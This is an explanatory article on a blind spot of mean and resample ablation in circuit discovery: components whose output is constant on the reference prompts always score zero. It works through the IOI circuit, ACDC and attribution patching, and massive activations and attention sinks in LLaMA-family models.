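# What Mean and Resample Ablation Miss: Model Components That Are Constant on the Reference Data

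## How circuits are found by replacing parts of a model

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, people try to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network arrives at its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

Much of the field relies on one kind of experiment. A researcher picks a behaviour of the model, replaces the output of one part of the model with another value, and checks whether the behaviour changes. The researcher repeats this for other parts, and those whose replacement changes the behaviour make up the circuit for that behaviour. Mean and resample ablation, two standard ways of choosing the replacement value, miss any part whose output is the same across the researcher's prompts, however heavily the model relies on it.

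*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that several of these projects share. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the model into parts. Then they repeatedly replace parts and discard those whose replacement makes no difference to that number.

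### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately.

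Elhage and colleagues gave the field its usual picture of how these pieces fit together. Every token position has a running total, the residual stream. Each head and each MLP layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. For a layer with twelve heads the update is

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂ + m

where x is the stream before the layer, the h terms are the outputs of the heads and m is the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token.

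Because the outputs of a model's parts are added together, a head's output stays available to every later layer, and replacing it means swapping one term in the sum for another. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge wherever the output of one part can feed another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Conmy and colleagues worked with about 32,000 edges in it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divides newer models into between 234 and 1,188 parts at the level of heads and MLP layers, and into between 229,376 and 350,208 at the level of single neurons inside the MLP layers.

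A *component* is any part of a model whose output a researcher can replace: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a learned feature, or an edge between two parts. A *circuit* is a subset of components hypothesised to carry out a given behaviour.

### Mary, John and the drink

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to identify the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, whose name appears twice.

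They generated their prompts from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from lists of common words. Each template has a version with the two opening names swapped, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first name or always the second.

Their main measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the model gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Because the measure compares only these two names, a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change it.

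The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads in seven groups. It implements a method a person might use: notice the names so far, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate Token Heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this information to the final position, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The other four groups support these heads, back them up, or make the correct answer less likely.

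Researchers still use IOI as a test case four years after that result. Li and Subramani included it among their six tasks for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) used IOI to test all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small.

### Three ways to replace an output

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output during a run to see what depends on it. For example, one of the Name Mover Heads, head 9 in layer 9, adds a vector to the stream at "to", the last token of the example sentence. This vector raises the logit of "Mary". To ablate the head, we have to choose what to put in the vector's place.

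The simplest choice is to replace the head's output with a vector of zeros, which is called *zero ablation*. The head then adds nothing to the sum. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. They objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing it can disturb computations unrelated to Mary or John.

In *mean ablation*, the researcher runs the model on a collection of other prompts, records the head's vector at the matching position in each, and replaces the head's original vector with the average of these. The names vary from prompt to prompt, so the average doesn't favour Mary. But the average keeps whatever the recorded vectors have in common. Wang and colleagues intended this, and their example of what mean ablation preserves is "the fact that a head is outputting a name".

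*Resample ablation* replaces the head's vector with the one it produces on a single other prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The names come from an example in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). The researcher runs the model on this prompt, saves the head's vector at the final "to", and pastes it into the run on the original prompt.

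In symbols, write a(x) for the component's output on the prompt x. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of a(r) over many other prompts r, and resample ablation replaces it with a(r) for one of them. (There is also optimal ablation, which uses a constant found by training.)

Redwood Research preferred resampling to mean ablation. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) argued that an average can be a vector the model never produces on any real input, much as the average of the points on a ring lies in the empty middle, and nobody knows what later layers will do with it. They also argued that mean ablation turns a component into a fixed offset, which misrepresents it if the model depends on its variation. Both objections are reasonable, but neither applies to a component that doesn't vary, because its mean is a value it actually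 produces and it has no variation to lose.

The terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing among the names used for resampling or something very close to it. Researchers also run the exchange in both directions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the altered prompt, paste in a vector from the original, and check whether the right answer comes back. This tests what is enough to restore a behaviour, while ablation tests what breaks it, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can pick out different components.

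### Where the replacement values come from

Mean and resample ablation both use two sets of prompts. Researchers measure the effect of an ablation on the *evaluation data* and get the replacement values from the *reference data*. Zero ablation needs no reference data.

Wang and colleagues used the IOI prompts as evaluation data. They made a second set, the ABC prompts, as reference data. These fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer.

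Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. The ablated model would still have received part of the solution. Wang and colleagues saw that mean ablation preserves any fact that holds throughout the reference data, and they built the ABC prompts to remove this one. They deliberately preserved grammatical information by averaging within each template separately, because a given token position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

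The reference data determine which information an ablation removes. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss several options for such a sentence. Replacing the names while keeping the pattern of repetition identifies the components that represent which names are present. Replacing the second "John" with a third name identifies the components that handle the repetition. He et al. changed only which name is repeated, so each of their counterfactual prompts (prompts matched to the original but altered in a chosen respect) still repeats a name and shares nearly everything else with the original.

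Some researchers keep the prompts used for averaging separate from those used for evaluation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) took its averages from a large set of arithmetic problems that did not overlap with the evaluation problems. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) took them from 500 random examples of the dataset that also supplied the test. Separate samples are good practice, but they don't help when a component's output is constant. If a component gives the same output on every arithmetic problem, its average over a new set of arithmetic problems will still be that output.

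### How good is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues used the ABC prompts first to find the circuit and then to test it. To find it, they started at the logits and worked backwards. They replaced a head's output with its value on an ABC prompt, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, and measured the change in the logit difference. If the change was large, they added the head to the circuit and made it one of the next targets. Conmy and colleagues later automated this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC, which resamples one edge at a time and permanently deletes it if the output changes by less than a set threshold. On a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

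The test measures *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit matches the full model on the evaluation data when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues left the 26 heads running at the token positions where the circuit uses them and mean-ablated all the other heads. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's score.

They ablated only heads, so "everything else" here means the other heads. Every MLP layer kept running, and the 87% is therefore the result for the 26 heads plus all of the MLP layers. In a separate check, the model could no longer do the task once they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

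The score also depends on the procedure used to measure it. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit and found lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, higher scores when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and scores well over 100% for some variants. Using more ABC prompts to compute the average also raised the score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) scored the 26 heads on a scale where 0 is the score when the circuit is ablated along with the rest of the model and 1 is the full model's score. The heads scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation and 0.906 with optimal ablation. Mean and resample ablation both used ABC reference prompts, and both leave constant outputs unchanged, so the large gap between their scores must have another cause. A high average score can also hide disagreement with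 the model on individual prompts. The circuit that scored 0.956 gave the same wrong answer as the model on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model gets wrong.

These definitions are still in use. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, defines faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with a zero, mean or resampled value. It reports several checks side by side because the choice among those values can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

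A faithful circuit may still leave things out. A circuit has *completeness* if it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour.

Suppose that GPT-2 small has a component that signals, at the last token, that a name comes next. It gives the same signal on every IOI prompt and every ABC prompt, because both kinds of prompt break off where a name belongs. Replacing the component's output on an IOI prompt with its average over the ABC prompts, or with its output on any one of them, therefore leaves that output unchanged.

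## Why a constant component gets a score of zero

That argument holds for every component whose output stays the same across both sets of prompts, and the proof is short. It doesn't depend on the use of names or GPT-2.

### The derivation

The proof uses notation from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). M(x, a) is the model's output on the prompt x when a researcher sets the output of component A to a and lets everything after A run as usual. In an ordinary run, A outputs a(x), so M(x, a(x)) is the normal output M(x). The score of an ablation is the difference between M(x, a) and M(x), measured with the researcher's chosen metric and averaged over the evaluation data.

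Suppose A produces the same vector c on every prompt in the reference data and the evaluation data. Mean ablation sets A to the average of many copies of c, which is c. Resample ablation sets A to one of the copies, which is also c. In both cases the ablated model outputs M(x, c), which equals M(x) because A already produces c on x.

The two runs give identical logits, so any metric, such as logit difference, probability or accuracy, has the same value for both. The proof also doesn't depend on the rest of the network. Even if every later layer read c and the model produced nonsense without it, the score would be exactly zero.

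Optimal ablation also gives a constant component a score of zero if the researcher trains the replacement constant on the same evaluation data. Li and Janson proved that this replacement does no more harm on average than mean or resample ablation, and neither of those does any harm when the component is already constant.

Leaving A out of the finished circuit doesn't lower the faithfulness score either. The faithfulness test sets A to c when A is outside the circuit, so the circuit still receives A's usual contribution.

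The score is guaranteed to be zero exactly when the replacement equals the value A would have produced on that prompt. Being constant on the evaluation data isn't enough. If A gives c on every evaluation prompt and a different vector d on the reference prompts, the ablation replaces c with d, and any effect of that change shows up in the score. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in", and some component represents the fact that the text is English. Reference values from "The Louvre is in" don't change that component's output. Values from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" do, so the ablation can find it.

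A component that scores zero may be constant, or it may do nothing. Conmy and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in a small model that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside their functions. An earlier manual analysis had put two heads from the first layer in the circuit. ACDC left them out, and Conmy and colleagues judged them "not actually relevant under the docstring distribution". Their reference prompts randomised the variable names. A head that responded in the same way to every docstring would also have scored zero on those prompts, so resampling can't show whether these two heads are constant or do nothing.

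### Is the zero a mistake?

Many researchers want constant components to score zero. In *How to think about activation patching*, Neel Nanda describes a model as a huge collection of circuits, many of which are active on any given prompt. On an IOI sentence, some of them probably detect that the text is English, that this is the second clause of a sentence, or that the next word should be a name. A researcher studying how the model chooses between Mary and John wants to hold these circuits fixed, and can do so without understanding them by using two prompts that differ only in the names.

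Nanda states that the experiment shows how the model finds the indirect object once it has identified the kind of sentence, but not how it identifies the kind of sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between these prompts identifies components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that signal that the answer is a country or that the sentence is about a political leader.

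Li and Janson's definition of importance also gives a constant component a score of zero. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component, and they require the replacement to carry no information about the particular prompt. A fixed vector meets that requirement and can replace a constant component without loss on the task's prompts. The score is correct under their definition, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the component, or that a circuit without the component is complete.

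### A worked example

Let A output a single number g, a gate that is 1 on task prompts and 0 on all other text. Let the logit difference, here called the margin, be 4g. The margin is 4 on task prompts. Without the gate, it would be 0 and the model would have no preference, so the whole behaviour depends on g.

Zero ablation sets g to 0 and loses the full 4 points. Mean and resample ablation using task prompts both set g to 1 and lose no points.

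Suppose a share p of the reference prompts are task prompts and the rest are ordinary text. Mean ablation sets g to p, which lowers the margin by 4(1 − p), to 4p. Resample ablation leaves g at 1 with probability p and sets it to 0 otherwise, so it lowers the margin by the same amount on average. With 90% task prompts, the gate scores 0.4, a tenth of what it contributes. A search may still discard a component with so low a score, so including a few off-task prompts in the reference data is a weak remedy.

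The two methods agree here only because the margin is a linear function of g. Suppose instead that the margin is 8 times the positive part of (g − 0.5), so that it is zero until g passes 0.5 and then rises to 4 at g = 1. The intact model behaves as before on task prompts. If half the reference prompts are on task, mean ablation sets g to 0.5, which lowers the margin from 4 to 0. Resample ablation leaves the gate open half the time, so it lowers the margin by 2 on average.

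| Share of task prompts in the reference data | Mean ablation, margin 4g | Resample ablation, margin 4g | Mean ablation, margin with threshold | Resample ablation, margin with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Resample ablation can also show a larger effect than mean ablation. If the margin is 8 times the smaller of g and 0.5, it reaches its maximum at g = 0.5, so mean ablation with half the prompts on task doesn't lower the margin. Resample ablation still lowers it by 2 on average. Mean ablation can therefore miss a gate that varies in the reference data. Redwood Research objected to this weakness of averages, which arises here because the gate never produces 0.5. But in the first row of the table, the two methods always agree, whatever function connects the gate to the answer.

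### What search algorithms do with a constant component

Automated searches test thousands of edges, and most of them build on the same comparison between an original and a replacement value.

**ACDC** starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, deleting an edge if resampling it changes the output by less than a threshold τ. It usually measures the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when the reduced model predicts the next token exactly as the full model does and grows as the predictions diverge.

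ACDC works from the output towards the input, so when it tests an edge leaving a constant component A, it has not yet deleted anything upstream of A. A still produces c, which is also the reference value. The divergence therefore rises by zero, which is below any positive threshold τ, so ACDC always deletes the edge. Researchers normally lower τ to get a larger circuit, but that can't restore A.

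Once ACDC has deleted every edge out of A, a component that feeds only A has no remaining route to the output, so ACDC deletes its edges too, even if its output varies a great deal. For example, several heads might process the changing words of a sentence and together produce a signal that a name comes next. If that signal is constant, ACDC deletes the whole chain that produces it.

**Edge attribution patching** is a faster method. ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge, whereas Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward run. The score for an edge is

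(value on the reference prompt − value on the original prompt) · gradient

where the gradient says how fast the metric changes when the edge's value changes slightly. They average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the k edges with the largest absolute values.

For a constant component, the first factor is a vector of zeros, so the score is zero however large the gradient is. In the example with margin 4g, the gradient is 4, which correctly indicates that the answer depends on the gate, but the method multiplies it by 1 − 1 and gets zero. In general, the score is only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing values. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation between the scores and the effects they measured by replacing values (R² = 0.27). For a constant component the estimate is exact, because the measured effect is also zero.

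A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the reference value and the original. This gives a better estimate when the effect is curved, but the method still multiplies by the same difference, which is zero for a constant component. A larger dataset doesn't help either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the common workflow as scoring each edge on each example and then averaging over the dataset, so an edge that scores zero on every example also gets an average of zero.

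Syed and colleagues warn that scores can also be zero because the gradient is zero. This happens with the KL divergence, which is at its minimum when the model is intact, so every edge scores zero. They avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference. A researcher would notice this failure at once because the method would return no ranking. A constant component's zero score is harder to notice because the other edges still get sensible scores and the resulting circuit looks reasonable.

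**Learned masks** have the same problem. One method that Conmy and colleagues adapted learns a number for each component that sets the mix between its original value and its reference value. Training pushes as many components as possible toward their reference values while preserving the output. For a constant component, both values are c, so changing the mix has no effect on the output, and training removes the component.

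**Contextual decomposition** searches without replacing values. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, and use a set of equations to follow both through the network. They first select the heads most relevant to the model's output, then look for heads relevant to those. This cut the search from hours to seconds.

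Their choice of starting point brings the zero back. The irrelevant part is the head's mean output over the reference data, and the relevant part is whatever remains after subtracting that mean. For IOI the reference data are the ABC prompts. A constant head equals its own mean, so its relevant part is zero from the start, and the equations keep it there:

- In a linear layer, the relevant part of the result is the relevant input multiplied by the weights, plus a share of the layer's bias in proportion to that product. If the relevant input is zero, both terms are zero.
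- In an attention head, the relevant parts of the attention scores are zero. The softmax function turns these into equal weights, which are not zero, but the next step multiplies them by the relevant part of the values, which is.

One head's score for another is the size of the relevant part divided by the size of the irrelevant part. For a constant head, the relevant part is zero, so the score is zero. Hsu and colleagues say that the initial split into these two parts corresponds to mean ablation.

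If a method doesn't use the subtraction, a constant component's score is not forced to zero in this way. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) ranks components without reference prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases of a prompt and looks for the directions that the paraphrases share. A component with a constant output can have a large gradient, so it could in principle rank highly. Whether it does is an open question that the paper's evaluation couldn't have answered. The evaluation gave the top-ranked components their values from altered prompts and measured how quickly performance fell. Doing this to a constant component would have changed nothing, so placing one near the top would have made the ranking look worse.

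### Nearly constant, or constant within a group

Real components rarely give exactly the same vector twice. Suppose the gate varies between 0.95 and 1 on task prompts and the margin is 4g. The gate then contributes between 3.8 and 4 points to the margin, but resampling it from another task prompt changes the margin by at most 0.2. The score reflects how much the gate varies and is a poor measure of how much it contributes.

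If a component is only nearly constant, we also have to assume that later layers don't respond too sharply to small changes in it. For example, if the margin were 80 times the positive part of (g − 0.95), a drop in g from 1 to 0.95 would reduce the margin from 4 points to 0, and the search would find the gate easily.

A component that varies across the whole dataset can also get a score of zero if it is constant within each group of matching prompts, because researchers usually draw each replacement from the same group.

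Wang and colleagues averaged activations over their ABC prompts within each template. If a component produces one vector for sentences about a store and another for sentences about a school, this ablation replaces each vector with itself. Averaging across templates would replace both with a mixture, which might reveal the component's effect. Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments used 50 examples from a single template, so any component that was constant across that template and its ABC counterpart was bound to be left out of the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the circuit a search returns depends on the template, and concludes that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is infeasible because nobody can try every template. Constancy within templates is one plausible reason for that dependence, though there may well be others.

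A component that encodes only token position gives the same vector at the fifth token of every prompt, even though its output changes from token to token within a prompt. Researchers normally replace a head's output at the fifth token with its output at the fifth token of another prompt, so replacing this component's output changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues saw this in models built with tracr, which compiles a known program into a transformer. They had to randomise the position information in the reference runs before ACDC recovered any of the components that depend only on position. This evidence is unusually clean because the compiled program was known to use those components.

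With counterfactual prompts, a component scores zero if it takes the same value on both prompts in each pair, even if that value differs from pair to pair. For instance, it may carry a variable name that both prompts share. Mean ablation over the whole dataset would change the value of such a component, so mean and resample ablation don't agree here as they usually do. Li and Janson class replacement with the value from the paired prompt as only a partial ablation, because that value depends on the original prompt and may reveal information about it.

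### Components that searches miss for other reasons

A search can also miss an important component whose output does change under ablation. This has two common causes that are easy to confuse with constancy, and each needs a different remedy.

A component can get a score of zero because another component backs it up. If two gates both equal 1 on task prompts and the margin is 4 times the larger gate, setting either gate to zero leaves the margin at 4, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure and ablated with zeros. ACDC deleted the first gate it tested and kept the other, while a gradient-based method found neither. Zero ablation always reveals a single gate g when the margin is 4g, but with two gates it works only if the researcher ablates both together.

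Nanda distinguishes two forms of redundancy. In parallel redundancy, as in this example, both components are always at work. In serial redundancy, a later component changes its behaviour when an earlier one fails. McGrath and colleagues reported serial redundancy in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect and made up for part of the loss.

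Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put the figure from that work at about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the original effect for a search to detect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured individual heads of the model Pythia-1B over a million tokens and also found that repair was common in later layers but imperfect. So a backup typically only reduces the score of the component it compensates for, while being constant makes a component's score exactly zero.

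*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions how much of this is a response to damage. It argues that some components already oppose the ablated component's effect in the intact model, so removing the effect also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

Backup heads are hard to find while the main components are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on IOI, where Wang and colleagues had documented eight backup heads for the three main Name Mover Heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that compared each head's role before and after removing the three main heads scored 0.941. Hsu and colleagues also found that contextual decomposition was especially good at identifying backup heads. Neither result carries over to constant components, because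 removing one component doesn't change the reference value for another.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by comparing the component's output on the original and reference prompts, both of which resample ablation already records. If the two vectors match, the ablation didn't change the component's output. If they differ and the model's output barely moves, a backup may have compensated for the change, or the component may be irrelevant.

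The second cause is the metric. A component that raises all names equally doesn't change the logit difference between two names, so even zero ablation gives it a score of zero. Without that component, though, the model may rank "the" or "it" above either name. Nanda treats the metric as a deliberate second control. Matched prompts hold the shared circuits fixed, and the logit difference cancels the circuits that decide whether to output a name at all.

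Effects can cancel across prompts as well. Suppose a gate g is 0.5 on half the task prompts and 1.5 on the other half, and the margin is 4g. The margins are then 2 and 6. Mean ablation sets g to 1, which makes every margin 4. Each margin changes by 2, but the average margin stays the same. Averaging the absolute changes would reveal the gate's effect.

A related problem affects components that push the model away from the right answer. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, it deletes any edge whose removal raises that difference, and Conmy and colleagues found that it never recovered the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the difference. With KL divergence, which counts any change from the model's normal output as damage, ACDC recovered some of these heads, but only at a very low threshold that kept 443 edges.

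These causes can combine. The component that signals "a name comes next" is constant on the IOI and ABC prompts, and if it raises the logits of all names equally, it also has no effect on the logit difference. To detect it, a researcher would need reference prompts that end where a name would not fit, and a metric such as the probability of "Mary", which falls when other kinds of words become more likely.

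## Components that are constant on almost every input

If a component's output is constant on the reference prompts but different on other text, better prompts can expose it. But a few activations in large language models have nearly the same value on almost any text, so changing the prompts doesn't expose them.

### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual streams of models such as LLaMA2-7B. In one middle layer of that model, the median activation had a magnitude of about 0.2, and the largest had a magnitude of 2,622. They called such outliers *massive activations* and loosely defined them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median.

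LLaMA2-7B usually has four massive activations. They occur in two fixed dimensions of the hidden state, at both the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. They appear in the output of layer 2 and keep roughly the same magnitude until layer 30. Each is a single number, so it is a much smaller component than a head or a layer, but a researcher can replace it in the same way.

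Across 100 long passages, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 5.5% of its mean. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation varied by only about 1%.

To see what depends on these numbers, Sun and colleagues overwrote them only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured accuracy on five sets of questions, and also perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

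| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these questions, so zeroing four numbers out of millions left the model with no measurable ability to answer them. Mean ablation of the same four numbers had almost no effect, even though the means were computed on different text from the test data.

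As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance didn't drop. The comparison is weak because changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller disturbance than changing 2,557 to zero.

### Zeroing doesn't always do this much damage

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Some of its WikiText perplexities are below.

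| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing these values stops some models, such as LLaMA-3.2-3B, from working but barely affects others, such as Phi-4. Mean ablation gives the same result for both models, so using it alone would miss this difference.

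Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged by zeroing their massive activations. Damage tended to be worse where these activations rose sharply in the first few layers, stayed level and dropped at the end. Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, and zeroing raised its perplexity to about 10²⁴. OLMo-2-1124-7B had no massive activations.

The "set to mean" column needs careful reading because Owen and colleagues began every text in these runs with a special start marker. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. When that token is always the same marker, every component gives the same output at the first position on every input, and mean ablation there must score zero. Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests without a marker, so their first token was an ordinary word that changed from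 text to text. The near-constant values they found are therefore a property of the model rather than a result of repeating the first token.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in small models. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, they zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia 160M, and its next-token prediction accuracy fell from 41.21% to 21.09%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 40.55%. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four cut accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%. Both models have massive activations at every token, whereas LLaMA2-7B has them at only one or two.

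### What switches the activations on

Models compute massive activations, even though a value that never changes could be stored in the weights. Researchers worked out this computation in 2026.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens trigger massive activations by putting almost every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.93% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Massive activations therefore depend mostly on a token's position and very little on which token it is.

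The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early MLP layer greatly amplifies any vector that points in that direction, and writes huge values into a few fixed places in the residual stream.
3. Later layers add their own outputs to the stream. In those places their contributions are a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the huge values persist.
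4. Near the end, one or more layers write values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

Full stops and line breaks go through something similar, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second step down to a single number in the input to the MLP layer. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is the number at position 894. In one example, it was 8.81 at the first token, where every other number was below 2 in magnitude, and it stayed near or below 1 at the other tokens. They then fed the layer random vectors, and massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into position 894 but not when they moved it into position 0 or 1742. They found a switch of this kind in all six models they examined, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters.

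Mao and colleagues also correct the derivation of the amplification in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which assumes that the layer's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. They found this approximately true for only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. In their own derivation, the layer's output approaches x² times a fixed vector as the switch value x becomes large, so doubling a large x roughly quadruples the massive activations.

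The size of a massive activation therefore carries almost no information about the text, but its presence depends on a condition that most tokens don't meet. Within a single text, the MLP layer's output differs sharply between the first token and the others. Researchers miss this difference because they compare the first token of one prompt with the first token of another. A search that treats the whole MLP layer as one component might still keep the layer, but only because its output varies at other tokens, so the search would not reveal the dependence on the massive activations.

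### A bias inside attention

Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as biases, like the fixed term b in a layer that computes Wx + b. The comparison is useful but slightly misleading because of how these activations affect attention.

Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. At a token with massive activations, a few numbers account for nearly all the length, so rescaling shrinks the rest almost to nothing. The rescaled vector is then much the same whatever the word was. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found this similarity in Qwen3-4B across texts from different tasks. Qwen3-4B doesn't put the same start marker at the beginning of every text, so its design doesn't guarantee the result.

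Heads in later layers compute attention from this nearly fixed vector, and many of them put most of their attention on it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output at each token into two sums:

output = (attention × value, summed over sink tokens) + (attention × value, summed over all other tokens)

The sum over sink tokens came out nearly the same at every token and on different inputs, as a bias would.

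A constant attention sink can still affect the output differently on different inputs. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so any attention on the sink reduces the attention left for other tokens. If nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the sink gets most of the attention, but if one token scores far higher than the sink, that token gets most of it instead.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. When Mao and colleagues set its switch value to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of the attention fell to about 46%.

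*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from models that replace many of their full attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. When full attention is rare, massive activations appear as isolated spikes just before the layers that still use it, and only at tokens that act as sinks. This fits the idea that the model produces them for use in attention.

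Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested the bias interpretation by training a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to serve as a bias. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues later found that this change does not prevent massive activations in every model.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* had more success by changing how the rescaling step works. In 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, this cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity stayed about the same (10.0 against 10.1). So a trained LLaMA model can collapse when its massive activations are removed, even though a similar model can learn to work without them. Ablation measures what one trained model depends on, which may be quite different from what the task requires.

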